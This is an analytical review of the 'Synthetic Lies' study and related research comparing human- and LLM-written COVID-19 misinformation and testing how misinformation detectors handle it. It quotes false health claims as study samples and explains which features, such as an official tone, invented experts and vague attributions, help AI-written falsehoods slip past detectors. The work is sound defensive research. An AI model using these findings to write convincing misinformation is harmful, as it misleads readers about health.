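# The "Synthetic Lies" study and the language of AI-generated misinformation

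## How the study paired human-written and AI-written misinformation

Misinformation is false or partly false information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. Both used to need a human writer. Now a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer a written prompt, can produce either in seconds. This raises the questions of whether LLM-written falsehoods read differently from human ones and whether existing defences still catch them.

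In *Synthetic Lies*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected human-written false stories about COVID-19 and had OpenAI's model GPT-3 write its own versions. The AI-written texts used more emotional words and more words of reasoning and hedging. An existing misinformation detector caught most of them, but missed more than it did in the human-written set. The study also examined whether journalists' guidelines for judging information still help, and found that the AI-written texts more often displayed the sources, evidence and caveats that such guidelines tell readers to look for. No readers took part, so the study cannot show whether people believe these texts.

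The study tested misinformation detectors, which are classifiers that label text true or false. It did not test AI-text detectors, which label text human-written or machine-written. If a machine writes a true story, a misinformation detector should label it true and an AI-text detector should label it machine-written.

Before this study, Kreps, McCain and Brundage had run three experiments with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, for *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). Readers mostly could not tell GPT-2's news text from human writing, though reading it barely changed their views on policy. Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021) then tested GPT-3 on six disinformation tasks, according to Global Government Forum's *AI could scale up disinformation campaigns, researchers warn* (2021). They concluded that it could help people produce moderate- to high-quality messages at a much greater scale,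 without replacing all of the people involved. Neither project had tested whether the usual defences against misinformation work on AI-written text.

Zhou became interested in AI-written misinformation in 2022, when she asked GPT-3 to explain how COVID-19 vaccines could cause cancer. The answer cited a researcher, an institute and a body of medical records. In AIhub's *Understanding AI-generated misinformation and evaluating algorithmic and human solutions*, she says she found the answer persuasive even though she had studied misinformation for some time.

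### Choosing the human originals

Zhou and colleagues needed stories that people had already verified as false. They looked for peer-reviewed, English-language COVID-19 datasets with public labels that people had assigned by consulting fact-checks. Three datasets qualified, and together they provided 12,408 false items.

The largest dataset, CONSTRAINT, supplied 5,100 items. Patwa, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting an Infodemic*, gathered its false items from social media and fact-checking websites. Another 3,727 came from COVID19-FNIR. Saenz, Kalathur Gopal and Shukla (2021), in *Covid-19 Fake News Infodemic Research Dataset (CoVID19-FNIR Dataset)*, scraped its false stories from Poynter, a journalism institute that hosted a shared database of fact-checks. The remaining 3,581 came from the COVID Rumor dataset. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A COVID-19 Rumor Dataset*, took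 rumours from news sites and Twitter and labelled them by fact-checkers' verdicts where they could find any, and sometimes by common sense where they could not.

Zhou and colleagues count 6,768 of these items as news stories and 5,640 as social media posts. They use "news" loosely, since Cheng and colleagues recorded rumour sentences rather than articles, and Saenz and colleagues describe their data as online posts from social media platforms. So the human-written news items are mostly claims of a sentence or two.

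The researchers used topic modelling to reduce 12,408 items to a number that people could read closely. Their method, Latent Dirichlet Allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to appear together. The user has to choose the number of topics. The researchers tried between five and thirty and kept five, which scored best on a measure of how closely related the top words in a topic are. Fewer than five might have scored better still, but the choice matters little because the topics served only to spread the sample. Going by their top words, the five topics cover the spread of the virus and ways to kill it; vaccines, masks and cures; lockdowns and governments, especially India's; hospitals, doctors and videos, often from Italy; and a political mix of Wuhan, Trump and case counts.

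The researchers selected the 50 documents that the model rated most typical of each topic, for a total of 250 (97 news items and 153 posts). They excluded corrections by fact-checking organisations and long threads that combined many claims, and replaced each with the next most typical document.

### From a story to a prompt

Narrative theory, a branch of literary studies, separates the story (what happens, and to whom) from the discourse (how somebody tells it). Zhou and colleagues used that split to strip each of the 250 documents down to four elements:

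- the story, such as "boiling water kills covid";
- the purpose, which is to report, to instruct or to comment;
- the evidence the text appeals to, if any, such as a photo or a memo;
- the type, news or ordinary post.

One researcher summarised each story and another checked the summary. After a trial run on 30 documents, two researchers separately coded the documents' purpose and evidence. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.87 out of a maximum of 1, so the coding was consistent. They classed 184 of the 250 documents as reports, 31 as instructions and 35 as commentaries. Only 112 mentioned any evidence.

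The researchers turned each story into two one-sentence prompts, one for a news item and one for a post, whichever type the original was. This produced the study's 500 narrative prompts. One is for a news item with instructions on using boiling water to kill the virus, "according to a research study".

The researchers entered the prompts into the version of GPT-3 that the paper calls davinci-002, the most capable one then available. They set its temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.7, a common choice for creative writing, and kept one result per prompt. They had signed up for personal use, not research, and saw no warnings while generating the set.

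Pairing the texts makes the comparison fairer. Each AI-written text tells the same story as a human-written one, for the same purpose and with the same evidence, so only the wording is free to vary. If the researchers had instead asked GPT-3 for 500 false claims about COVID-19 and compared them with the human ones, more anxious words in the AI texts might only have meant that the model had chosen more frightening subjects. The researchers compared the language of 250 pairs. The averages they report are consistent with the pairs also being matched by type, with 97 news originals compared with their AI news versions and 153 posts with their AI posts.

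Length also varied a lot. The AI-written texts averaged 119 tokens (the word fragments an LLM processes), or roughly 90 words. Patwa and colleagues report that the false items in CONSTRAINT average about 22 words. If the chosen originals resemble the rest of that dataset, GPT-3's texts were about four times as long. This difference matters little for a measure such as the share of emotional words in a text, but it matters a good deal for a yes-or-no question such as whether the text cites a source, because a longer text has more chances to do so.

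### One story in three versions

The paper prints one complete set. The human original claims that sunlight and hot drinks neutralise the coronavirus, that masks do not work, and that the virus is life-threatening only for people in high-risk groups.

The claim about sunlight and hot drinks is false. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, found no evidence that sun exposure kills the virus. It also reported that UNICEF had disowned a viral list of tips, circulated under UNICEF's name, that recommended hot water and sunshine.

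GPT-3's news version presents the remedy as the finding of a new study by researchers at the University of Southampton, while the human original mentions no study. The news version also states that masks protect less well than people had thought, because they block some of what an infected person emits but do not stop anyone from inhaling the virus. It qualifies only the third claim, repeating that the disease is life-threatening only for high-risk groups but adding that people of any age can fall seriously ill.

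The AI-written version kept the core of the story and added an institution, a mechanism and a caveat. The study paired the two versions to show such differences.

The post version opens by warning that a lot of misinformation is going around. It presents the sunlight cure and the doubts about masks as things "some people believe", and it ends by advising readers to wash their hands and wear a mask. It keeps only the last of the original's three claims, that the virus is deadly just for high-risk groups. A reader who followed its advice would be better off than one who had never seen it, but the study still classifies it as AI-written misinformation and prints it as the example.

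### Where the pairs do not match

Zhou and colleagues mention "rare cases" like this one, in which GPT-3 questioned or corrected the story in the prompt. One output expresses scepticism because no scientific evidence supports the claim. Another, about the Grenon family, who promoted a bleach product as a cure, includes a warning that drinking bleach can cause vomiting and death. The paper gives no count of such outputs, and they stayed in the set.

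AI-written texts that debunk a claim could skew each of the later comparisons. Such a text is bound to contain hedges and rival explanations, so it raises the AI-written set's scores for tentative language and for acknowledging alternatives. (The paper illustrates acknowledging alternatives with another of the Grenon outputs, which advises readers to see a doctor instead.) The problem is worse for detectors, because the study counts every AI-written text as false. A detector that correctly labelled a warning against bleach as true would be marked wrong.

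One of the study's examples of human-written misinformation is literally true. It states that a photo of a couple embracing has been shared hundreds of times with a claim that it shows two Italian doctors who died of COVID-19, and people did share the photo with that claim. The sentence reports the rumour without endorsing it, in the flat tone of someone about to refute it.

The study's item very likely came from a fact-check. Dunya News, in *Fake* (2020), ran a fact-check by the news agency AFP of a different picture, said to show Italy's president in tears. It opens in nearly the same way, by saying that a photo has been shared hundreds of times "alongside a claim that it shows" something. The next sentence begins by calling the claim false. Without everything from that sentence on, the text looks just like the study's item. The researchers had excluded fact-checkers' corrections, but a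 description without the verdict no longer looks like a correction.

The original rumour was worded very differently. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, preserved some of the posts. One user wrote, "So this was the last kiss of them!" and added that both were dead within the hour. Another credited the pair with saving more than 160 lives and ended with weeping emojis. The couple were in fact travellers whom a press photographer photographed at Barcelona airport on 12 March 2020, according to an AFP report that BOOM also carried.

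Working from the neutral description, GPT-3 announced the doctors' deaths with the words "it is with great sadness" and offered condolences to their families. Zhou and colleagues present this pair as an example of AI amplifying emotion. GPT-3's version is more emotional than the fact-checker's sentence, but it is, if anything, more restrained than what people were actually posting.

More than one of the 250 originals probably has this fault, given the datasets they came from, but the exact number is unknown. Patwa and colleagues print a handful of sample items, and one they label fake is a fact-checking site's accurate headline, which says that a scene from a TV series has gone viral as a picture of dead doctors in Italy. *Fake News Detection and Behavioral Analysis* (2023) shows another item labelled "Fake", from a dataset whose size matches most of CONSTRAINT, in which "Experts Call Out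 Claims" that cow dung, yoga and traditional medicine can prevent or treat COVID-19. COVID19-FNIR may have a similar problem. Poynter's *Fighting the Infodemic* describes fact-checkers logging falsehoods in a shared spreadsheet, so the wording that Saenz and colleagues scraped may often be the fact-checkers' own.

The sampling may have made matters worse. The top words of the hospital topic include "claim", "video" and "show", words fact-checkers use to describe rumours. If the topic model sorted texts partly by this wording, then picking the topic's 50 most typical documents would have favoured these descriptions.

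Like the self-correcting outputs, the neutral summaries would widen the gap between the two sets. They make the human-written set look calmer than real rumours are, which exaggerates how much emotion GPT-3 adds. A detector trained on similar data could also learn to treat the fact-checkers' phrasing as a sign of falsehood, and so do better on the human-written set than on real rumours. The gap may still be real, and a recount without the doubtful pairs would show how much of it is due to these faults.

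### Limits the authors state

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one model and one topic. They think the results carry over to public health and crisis communication, and they expect general patterns such as added detail to hold for other subjects, though they did not test any. They concede that a one-sentence prompt loses some of the original's nuance. They also describe their tests of the detector and the guidelines as exploratory, because both were designed with human-written misinformation in mind.

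Zhou told AIhub that after ChatGPT came out, she gave it the same prompts and got better answers, some of which included corrections. Anyone who repeats the study on a newer model will have to separate the corrections from the AI-written misinformation before comparing it with the human-written kind.

The authors also assumed that people had written everything in the three datasets, none of which mentions AI-generated text. The dates support this assumption, because OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 only in late June 2020. Most of the material predates that month, and none is later than December 2020. The datasets could include a few machine-written items, but hardly enough to matter. They are more likely to be contaminated by text that fact-checkers wrote, which the stated limitations do not mention.

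## How the AI-written texts differed in language

Zhou and colleagues compared the paired texts by counting words by category, searching for the words most distinctive of each set, and reading the texts themselves.

### Counting words

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a program with a dictionary that sorts words into categories. "Love" and "good" are positive-emotion words, "because" is a causation word, "maybe" is a tentative word, and "lol" is netspeak, a kind of informal language. The program looks up every word of a text and reports the percentage in each category. A 50-word post with two positive-emotion words scores 4% for positive emotion. LIWC counts words regardless of context, so "dangerous" is a risk word both in a scare story about vaccines and in a warning against drinking bleach.

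By this measure, the AI-written texts had 39% more emotion words than the human-written ones, 48% more cognitive-process words and 89% fewer informal words. Cognitive-process words are those used in reasoning, and GPT-3 used more of nearly every kind, including words for causes, insights, contrasts and doubts. Although it hedged more than the human writers, it didn't use fewer words of certainty. It used 10% more, a difference that could easily be chance.

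The percentage changes are relative to low base rates. Emotion words rose from 3.06 to 4.27 per 100 words, or about one extra word in a typical 90-word AI-written text. Cognitive-process words rose from 5.80 to 8.57 per 100, or two to three extra words per text. Informal words fell from 0.75 to 0.08 per 100, an 89% drop but a difference of less than one word per 100. Anxious words in posts more than doubled, which adds about one anxious word for every four posts.

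The texts within each set also varied a great deal. The study's appendix reports this spread as standard deviations. The gap in emotion words is about 0.4 standard deviations, and the gaps in cognitive-process and informal words are about 0.6. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-written text would have a higher share of emotion words than a randomly chosen human-written one about six times in ten. The tendency is real across hundreds of texts, but it is a poor guide to whether a person or an AI wrote a particular text.

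Zhou and colleagues tested each difference with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. They ran it on 29 categories, once for all the pairs, once for news and once for posts, which makes 87 tests. They report no correction for multiple tests. Even if the two sets did not differ, about four of the 87 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

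The main results would remain significant after a correction for multiple testing. The strictest common method divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0017 for the 29 tests on all pairs. The results for emotion, cognitive-process and informal words all have p-values below 0.001. Some weaker findings, such as the 31% fall in words about seeing, would no longer be significant.

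### More emotion in posts than in news

GPT-3 added more emotion to posts than to news. In posts, emotion words rose by 46%, from 3.21 to 4.69 per 100 words. In news, they rose by 27%, from 2.84 to 3.60, but the evidence for that rise is much weaker.

This difference between posts and news comes almost entirely from positive words, which rose by 64% in posts and 21% in news. Negative words rose by 30% in both. The study reports the rise in negative words as significant only for posts, but that may be entirely because the news sample was smaller (97 pairs, compared with 153 pairs of posts).

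Zhou and colleagues suggest that the added emotion could catch readers' attention and encourage them to share, and note that people are more fearful in a health crisis. The word counts only partly support this. Across all the pairs, GPT-3 added more positive words than negative ones, and the rise in words for sadness and anger was too small to rule out chance. Only anxious words fit the idea that the added emotion stokes fear, and they are rare. The fact-checkers' wording in some of the originals also inflates the rise.

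The researchers also report that GPT-3 changed its style to suit the format, writing more analytically than people in news and less analytically in posts. On LIWC's 100-point scale for analytic style, AI-written news scored 90 and the human-written originals 87, while AI-written posts scored 80 and their originals 89. Only the difference for posts is statistically significant.

### Distinctive words

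The Sparse Additive Generative model (SAGE) doesn't use categories, so it can find differences that LIWC's categories don't cover. It compares how often each word or short phrase appears in two sets of texts and gives the highest scores to those that are much more common in one set. A built-in penalty keeps very rare words from scoring high by chance, such as when a word appears twice in one set and never in the other.

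The most distinctive words in GPT-3's news versions included "said", "government", "country", "according", "residents" and "research". Its posts shared several of these and added "experts". Such words are typical of news agency reports. Distinctive terms in the human-written texts included "post", "image" and "quote", along with dates and times such as "Mar 20" and "pm". Zhou and colleagues conclude that people referred to time and evidence more than GPT-3 did.

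With only 250 short originals, a few texts can determine what appears on such a list. The human list includes "qwertyu", a run of neighbouring keyboard keys. It also includes "paid mandatory", "close weeks march" and "starting march". All three match a hoax printed elsewhere in the paper, in which Florida orders paid mandatory leave and closes its schools for two weeks from 6 March. Several of the time references therefore probably come from one chain message, perhaps in versions for different states. Fact-checkers also use "post" and "image" to describe rumours, so these words may be weak evidence of how people spread them.

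### What the researchers found by reading

Three researchers read all the texts and noted how each AI-written one differed from its original. They grouped their notes into four patterns, and one researcher then marked which patterns each of the 500 AI-written texts contained. A text could have several or none.

The most common pattern was added detail, which appeared in 339 texts (67.8%). In one original, an officer's attempt to enforce the lockdown sparks an assault at an Indian temple. GPT-3's version described a group of men beating the officer with sticks and continuing to kick him as he lay on the ground. In another original, unnamed doctors claim that inhaling steam eradicates the virus. GPT-3 attributed the claim to a named specialist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and added quotations he had supposedly given to Fox News.

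In 148 texts (29.6%), GPT-3 included a conclusion that summed up the message, treated a single event as a sign of something larger, or gave readers next steps. A personal tone appeared in 141 (28.2%), some of which included the greeting "Hi everyone". Only 66 (13.2%) included an uncertainty or limitation, for example that the police had not identified a man or that a finding needed more research.

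These figures describe only the AI-written texts, because the researcher did not count the same patterns in the human originals. Zhou and colleagues report finding no clear difference in personal tone between the two sets, so the 28.2% figure for personal tone in GPT-3's texts should not be read as a contrast with human writing. The final counts also rest on one person's judgement, with no second coder to measure agreement.

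Another problem is that the AI-written texts were longer. A person asked to expand the same claim to 90 words would have added detail too, so the study cannot separate GPT-3's tendency to include detail from its tendency to write more.

The difference in length affects LIWC's percentages less, except in rare categories. A 22-word text scores 0 for anxiety if it has no anxious words and 4.5 if it has one, while a longer text can score in between. The averages are still comparable, but this unevenness can distort a test that ranks the pairs.

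### Signs of lying or signs of AI

GPT-3 may write this way only when it produces falsehoods, or it may write this way about everything. *Synthetic Lies* cannot show which, because it contains no true texts and only compares false texts written by people with false texts written by GPT-3.

A misinformation detector or a careful reader could use linguistic signs of falsehood to pick out false texts, whoever wrote them. Relying instead on signs of AI authorship would lead them to flag an AI-written public health notice as readily as an AI-written hoax.

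AI text differs from human text even when nobody has asked for anything false. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024) collected 13,371 *New York Times* articles published after the release of the six LLMs they studied. For each article, they gave every model the headline and the first three words of the opening paragraph, and let it write the rest. The journalists expressed more fear and disgust and less joy than the models. The models used more numbers, symbols and pronouns, and differed more from the journalists than from one another.

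These machine-written openings could be false, because the models had to invent whatever the headline left out. But the models were instructed to continue a news story, so an intention to mislead cannot explain the style.

Length does not explain the differences between AI and human texts either. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026), Alsadhan asked six LLMs for English tweets conveying an emotion and Arabic texts conveying a personality trait, and told them to match the typical length of the human texts in each language. Classifiers still separated the AI texts from the human ones with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines the share of AI texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1.) The classifiers did worse after a paraphrasing tool reworded the AI texts, which suggests that they relied on surface habits of wording. Classifiers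 trained to recognise emotions in human writing also did poorly on AI writing, so the models seem to express the same feelings in different words than people do.

### The Portuguese repeat

The most direct test is a study from Portugal, *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* (Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro, 2026), which followed the method of *Synthetic Lies* but added true articles. The researchers collected about 200 Portuguese news articles on politics, health, sport and other subjects, half of them true and half false. They reduced each article to a narrative prompt and had GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B write new versions from it.

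They fixed several other weaknesses. They used human-written articles rather than one-line claims as their originals, removed texts from fact-checking sites, and corrected for multiple testing. They also compared their false articles with 20 that predated ChatGPT, in case some of the "human" ones were machine-written, and found similar language in both.

The table shows how much the AI-written texts differed from their human counterparts in each study. Drive words refer to goals and motives, such as achievement, power, reward and risk. Where there are two figures, they are the lowest and highest for the three models.

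| Word category | GPT-3, false stories (Zhou and colleagues) | Newer models, true news (Rodrigues and colleagues) | Newer models, false news (Rodrigues and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | −89% | −54% to −72% | −54% to −64% |
| Positive emotion | +50% | +114% to +133% | +70% to +79% |
| Drives | +15% | +42% to +57% | +37% to +45% |
| Causation | +50% | +52% to +67% | +38% to +54% |
| All cognitive processes | +48% | +51% to +54% | +22% to +33% (not significant) |
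| Anxiety | +59% | +5% to +57% (not significant) | −39% to −46% |
| Anger | +17% (not significant) | −15% to −23% (significant for two of three models) | −33% to −51% |

The top four rows are strong evidence against a linguistic signature of falsehood. AI-written stories used fewer informal words and more words for positive emotion, drives and causes, whether they were true or false. The increase in positive-emotion words was larger in true news. Cognitive-process words, which in *Synthetic Lies* looked like a way of making lies sound reasoned, increased significantly only in true news. Someone who treated formal, upbeat, well-reasoned prose as a warning sign would distrust accurate AI-written news at least as much as false AI-written news.

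The SAGE results also support this. Rodrigues and colleagues ran SAGE six times, on true and false news for each of the three models, and the Portuguese for "but also" was distinctive of the AI text every time. People writing false news favoured everyday words such as "so" and "because", while people writing true news favoured dates and official titles. In *Synthetic Lies*, by contrast, dates were distinctive of the false human texts, which makes it even more likely that the chain message produced that result.

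In false news, all three models used far fewer anxious and angry words than the human writers did. Rodrigues and colleagues attribute this to training that steers newer models away from upsetting material, and suggest that human writers of false news use negative emotion to provoke a reaction. If so, AI-written false news lacks one sign of human-written false news, and readers who have learned to distrust angry or frightening posts would be less likely to suspect it.

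These differences don't give readers a way to tell false AI-written articles from true ones. Each percentage compares an AI set with its own human counterpart, and human-written false news may well be angrier than human-written true news to begin with. The figures therefore don't show whether GPT-4o's false articles are more or less anxious than its true ones.

GPT-3 had increased anxious language by 59%, but the newer models reduced it. Safety training could explain the change, but so could differences in the language, the subject or the human originals. GPT-3 rewrote short claims about a pandemic, some of them in a fact-checker's neutral wording, while the newer models rewrote full articles by people who wanted to provoke a reaction.

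"True" here describes the story in the prompt, and a model that expands a true summary into an article can still invent a figure or a quotation. Rodrigues and colleagues tidied the format of the outputs but report no fact-check of them. They also deleted standard disclaimers, including a note that the news item was fictitious and only an example. The study therefore compares texts written from true and false stories, which is close to, but not quite the same as, comparing true texts with false ones.

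### Outside the news

Some of these differences are signs of AI writing only in certain settings. In *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared people's replies to 24,114 posts on Reddit mental health forums with replies by GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. One of the researchers, Munmun De Choudhury, had also worked on *Synthetic Lies*.

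Here AI used fewer positive words than people. GPT-4-Turbo's replies had 3.2 per 100 words, 17% fewer than the 3.8 in human replies, and the other two models were also below the human level. The difference is small, at 0.12 standard deviations, but both studies of misinformation found the opposite. Causation words were also 47% less common than in human replies, whereas GPT-3 had used them about 50% more than people did. Words for sadness were 74% more common with GPT-4-Turbo but less common with Llama and Mistral.

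Netspeak was 97% less common in the AI replies than in the human ones, the same difference as in *Synthetic Lies*. Angry words were 90% less common, in line with the result for the Portuguese false news. The AI replies were again longer, averaging 160 words compared with 77 for the human replies.

These models seem to write in a formal style fairly consistently, but whether their text is "more emotional" or "more reasoned" than human writing depends on what the human writers were doing. GPT-3's text sounds emotional compared with a bare claim about the virus, while GPT-4-Turbo's sounds slightly less positive than messages from people comforting a stranger on a forum.

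### When a model is asked to mislead

The best way to isolate the effect of deception is to compare a model's misinformation with its own neutral text. In a small side experiment in *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B for both kinds of text on each of five topics, then counted phrases from a fixed list.

The texts written from misinformation prompts used vague references, such as "many residents", "some experts", "local officials" and "in recent months". These references appeared 0.90 to 1.68 times per paragraph, depending on the topic, but never in the neutral texts. The misinformation texts also used shorter words in nearly every comparison. The researchers suggest that vagueness makes a claim harder to check, since a reader can look up a named official but not "local officials".

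This result comes closest of the language results to a signature of deception, because the model and topic stay the same and only the request changes. It rests on two fairly small models and on 18 to 34 texts per model and topic for each kind of prompt. The difference may also reflect the request more than any falsehood in the texts. Kanaan and colleagues checked 150 texts from their main collection, which other models had written in response to similar requests, and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. They did not check the side experiment's texts this way, but a model told to mislead can evidently respond with a slanted or vague account of something true.

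*Synthetic Lies* found that AI text added detail, while Kanaan and colleagues found that it was vague. These findings are compatible because the two studies compared AI text with different things. *Synthetic Lies* compared GPT-3's text with human claims of a sentence or two, and almost any 90-word version of such a claim will contain more detail. Kanaan and colleagues compared models' text with the same models' neutral writing on the same topic, which is a much higher standard. A paragraph in which "some experts" warn "many residents" about a new treatment is more detailed than the bare claim that the treatment is dangerous, but vaguer than a report that names the experts and the town.

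GPT-3 attributed invented remarks to a Vanderbilt specialist, but its most distinctive words also included "experts", "government" and "residents", which can all refer to people no reader could trace.

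## Whether automated detectors miss AI-written misinformation

Few readers have time to trace an unnamed expert, so some of the work of spotting misinformation falls to software. Three figures describe how well a misinformation detector does it:

- recall, the share of false texts that it correctly flags;
- the false alarm rate, the share of true texts that it wrongly flags as false;
- precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

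Precision depends on how common misinformation is, as well as on the detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are false, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It flags 95 false posts and 90 true ones, so its precision is only 51%.

### The CT-BERT test

Zhou and colleagues looked for detectors with public code that used any of their three source datasets. All the ones they found came from a 2021 competition to spot false COVID-19 posts in the CONSTRAINT data. They chose the detector that won against 165 other teams, with an F1 score of 0.987. It builds on COVID-Twitter-BERT (CT-BERT), a language model trained on tweets about the pandemic from January to April 2020, before OpenAI opened access to GPT-3.

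The researchers tested the detector on 500 AI-written and 500 human-written false texts. It missed 27 of the AI-written texts (recall 0.946) and 2 of the human-written ones (recall 0.996), a gap that chance would very rarely produce (p < 0.00001). The detector still caught about 95% of the AI-written texts, although it was not designed for them.

The researchers then read the 27 missed texts. Some had complicated sentences, such as a string of conditions telling sick people to wear a mask blue side out and healthy people to wear it white side out. Thirteen mixed facts with falsehood, for example by using stay-at-home orders and testing programmes to explain false case numbers. Many sounded like official announcements, with phrases such as "taking steps to prevent" and few emotional words such as "kill". Twenty-one mentioned an authority such as the government or the World Health Organization.

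A detector trained on texts in which health agencies mostly told the truth could well treat an official tone as a sign of truth. But "Synthetic Lies" does not report how many of the 473 texts that the detector caught also mentioned an authority. "Government" was one of GPT-3's most distinctive words overall, so finding an authority in 21 of the 27 missed texts may not be unusual.

The two sets differed in more than authorship. The study had only 250 human originals, so at least half of the 500 human-written texts were not counterparts of the AI-written ones. The AI-written texts were also long enough that the researchers had to raise the detector's length limit from 128 tokens to 512. The detector was trained on posts from CONSTRAINT, which also supplied two-fifths of the human-written texts. It may have missed more AI-written texts partly because they were longer and less like its training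 data. A few of the misses may be correct classifications, since GPT-3 sometimes debunked the story in its prompt.

The larger problem is that the test included no true texts. When every text is false, every flag is correct, so precision is always 1.00. A program that flagged everything would have scored 1.00 on recall, precision and F1, beating CT-BERT. The competition result shows that CT-BERT does not flag human-written posts indiscriminately, but the study did not measure how often it would flag true texts written by GPT-3.

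### A test with the opposite result

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on both true and false news in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. The detectors caught AI-written false news more reliably than human-written false news.

The researchers started with true and false human-written articles about celebrities and politics. ChatGPT wrote a new false article from the headline and description of each existing one, producing 4,084 about celebrities and 97 about politics. They then trained ten detectors on human-written true news, human-written false news and AI-written false news.

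On the celebrity articles, a detector based on the language model RoBERTa-Large caught 99.9% of the AI-written false news and 78% of the human-written false news. All ten detectors caught a larger share of the AI-written false news than of the human-written false news, and each caught at least 97.9% of the AI-written articles.

The researchers next had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. RoBERTa-Large wrongly labelled 76% of these as false, compared with 19% of human-written true articles. Much of its success in detecting AI-written false news evidently came from flagging AI text of any kind.

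A further experiment supports that explanation. Su and colleagues built simpler detectors that classify articles by features such as word length and punctuation. For the celebrity articles, they then removed the features that differed significantly between AI-written and human-written false news. One detector's recall on AI-written false news fell from 96% to 87%, while its recall on human-written false news rose from 47% to 54%, which indicates that it had been relying partly on signs of AI authorship.

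The remedy was to add AI-paraphrased true articles to the training data. RoBERTa-Large then classified 91% of such articles as true, and its recall on human-written false news rose from 78% to 84%. The before-and-after comparison leaves out AI-written false news, so the remedy may have lowered the original 99.9% figure.

### How the training texts shape the result

A classifier learns whatever features predict the labels in its training data, whether they are features of falsehood itself or only happen to accompany it in those examples. How it classifies AI-written text therefore depends on which AI-written texts were in the training data and how people labelled them.

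A detector trained only on human-written texts has no examples linking AI style to true or false content. It classifies an AI-written text according to the human-written texts it most resembles, so a false text that reads like an official notice may be classified as true if the official notices in the training data were true.

If developers add AI-written texts to a detector's training data and all of them are false, AI style becomes an almost perfect predictor of falsehood. The detector then catches nearly all AI-written misinformation, but it also flags accurate news that an AI has paraphrased. If developers also add true AI-written texts, AI style alone no longer indicates that a text is false, and the detector has to rely on other features.

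Rodrigues and colleagues trained an existing detector, which combines many small decision trees, only on a large collection of human-written Portuguese news. Among human-written articles it had not seen before, it missed 4 of 103 false ones and wrongly flagged 10 of 103 true ones. Among AI-written articles, it missed 36 of 103 false ones and, based on its reported accuracy of 75%, wrongly flagged about 15 of 103 true ones. Most of the extra errors were therefore misses. This would be expected if the detector had learned to associate informal, angry writing with false news, because the AI-written false articles were less informal and less angry.

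| Detector | AI-written texts in training | Recall on human-written false texts | Recall on AI-written false texts | False alarm rate on AI-written true texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-BERT (Zhou and colleagues) | None | 99.6% | 94.6% | Not tested |
| Portuguese detector (Rodrigues and colleagues) | None | 96% | 65% | About 15% |
| RoBERTa-Large (Su and colleagues) | False only | 78% | 99.9% | 76% |
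| RoBERTa-Large, retrained (Su and colleagues) | False and true | 84% | Not given | 9% |

*Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that detectors trained only on human-written articles can do well on AI-written false news, though the reverse does not hold. CT-BERT's 94.6% fits that finding better than the Portuguese detector's 65%. Results probably also depend on how the true and false human-written texts in each dataset differ. The 2023 paper advises developers to use a smaller share of AI-written news in training than the detector will process in use, to offset the bias against AI text.

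### Language models as detectors

An LLM can also judge a text without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot detection. Chen and Shu tested GPT-4 and several weaker models this way in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023). They started with 270 human-written false items about politics, 231 about celebrities and 86 about COVID-19. ChatGPT then paraphrased each item, rewrote it in a more serious style, or expanded its opening sentences into a news article.

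GPT-4 detected 48.6% of the human-written political items from PolitiFact, 41.7% of the paraphrases and only 22.0% of the expansions. For COVID-19, its recall fell from 52.7% on the human-written items to 27.5% on the expansions. Its recall did not fall on the celebrity stories from GossipCop, but it was very low throughout, at 3.8% on the human-written items and 5.1% on the expansions.

The small drop for paraphrases suggests that wording explains only part of the loss. An expansion keeps the opening of the original article and replaces the rest, so GPT-4 was judging different content as well as a different style. Prompting it to reason step by step narrowed the gap only a little, raising its recall on the political items to 62.6% for human-written items and 41.6% for expansions.

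The pattern did not hold for every model. Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model, detected 19.8% of the human-written COVID-19 items but 34.9% of ChatGPT's expansions of them. Chen and Shu's AI-written set contains no true items, so these figures, like CT-BERT's, measure only recall. A model that labeled more items false would have scored higher even if it could not distinguish true from false any more accurately.

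### The limits of style

Retraining a detector on true AI-written news removes a misleading cue, but the detector then needs another way to tell true articles from false ones. If the same model writes an accurate article and a false one, both may have the same formal tone and neat conclusion, and differ only in a date or a cause of death. Schuster and colleagues argued in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2020) that stylometry, the measurement of writing style, cannot separate truth from falsehood in that situation. The similarities between true and false AI-written news in the Portuguese study support this argument.

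Style is also a weak guide to whether human writing is true. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which stylistic features separated extremely partisan news from mainstream news fairly well (F1 of 0.78) but separated false news from true news poorly (F1 of 0.46). A style-based detector may therefore flag accurate news because of how the outlet writes.

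The alternative is an evidence-based detector, which searches for documents about a text's claims and compares them with the text. If an article gives the wrong cause for an explosion, a report from the scene can expose the error even if the article reads like real news.

### Detection in 2026

The detectors and text generators in the 2023 studies are several generations old. A newer benchmark shows how much LLMs have improved as detectors and which falsehoods they still miss.

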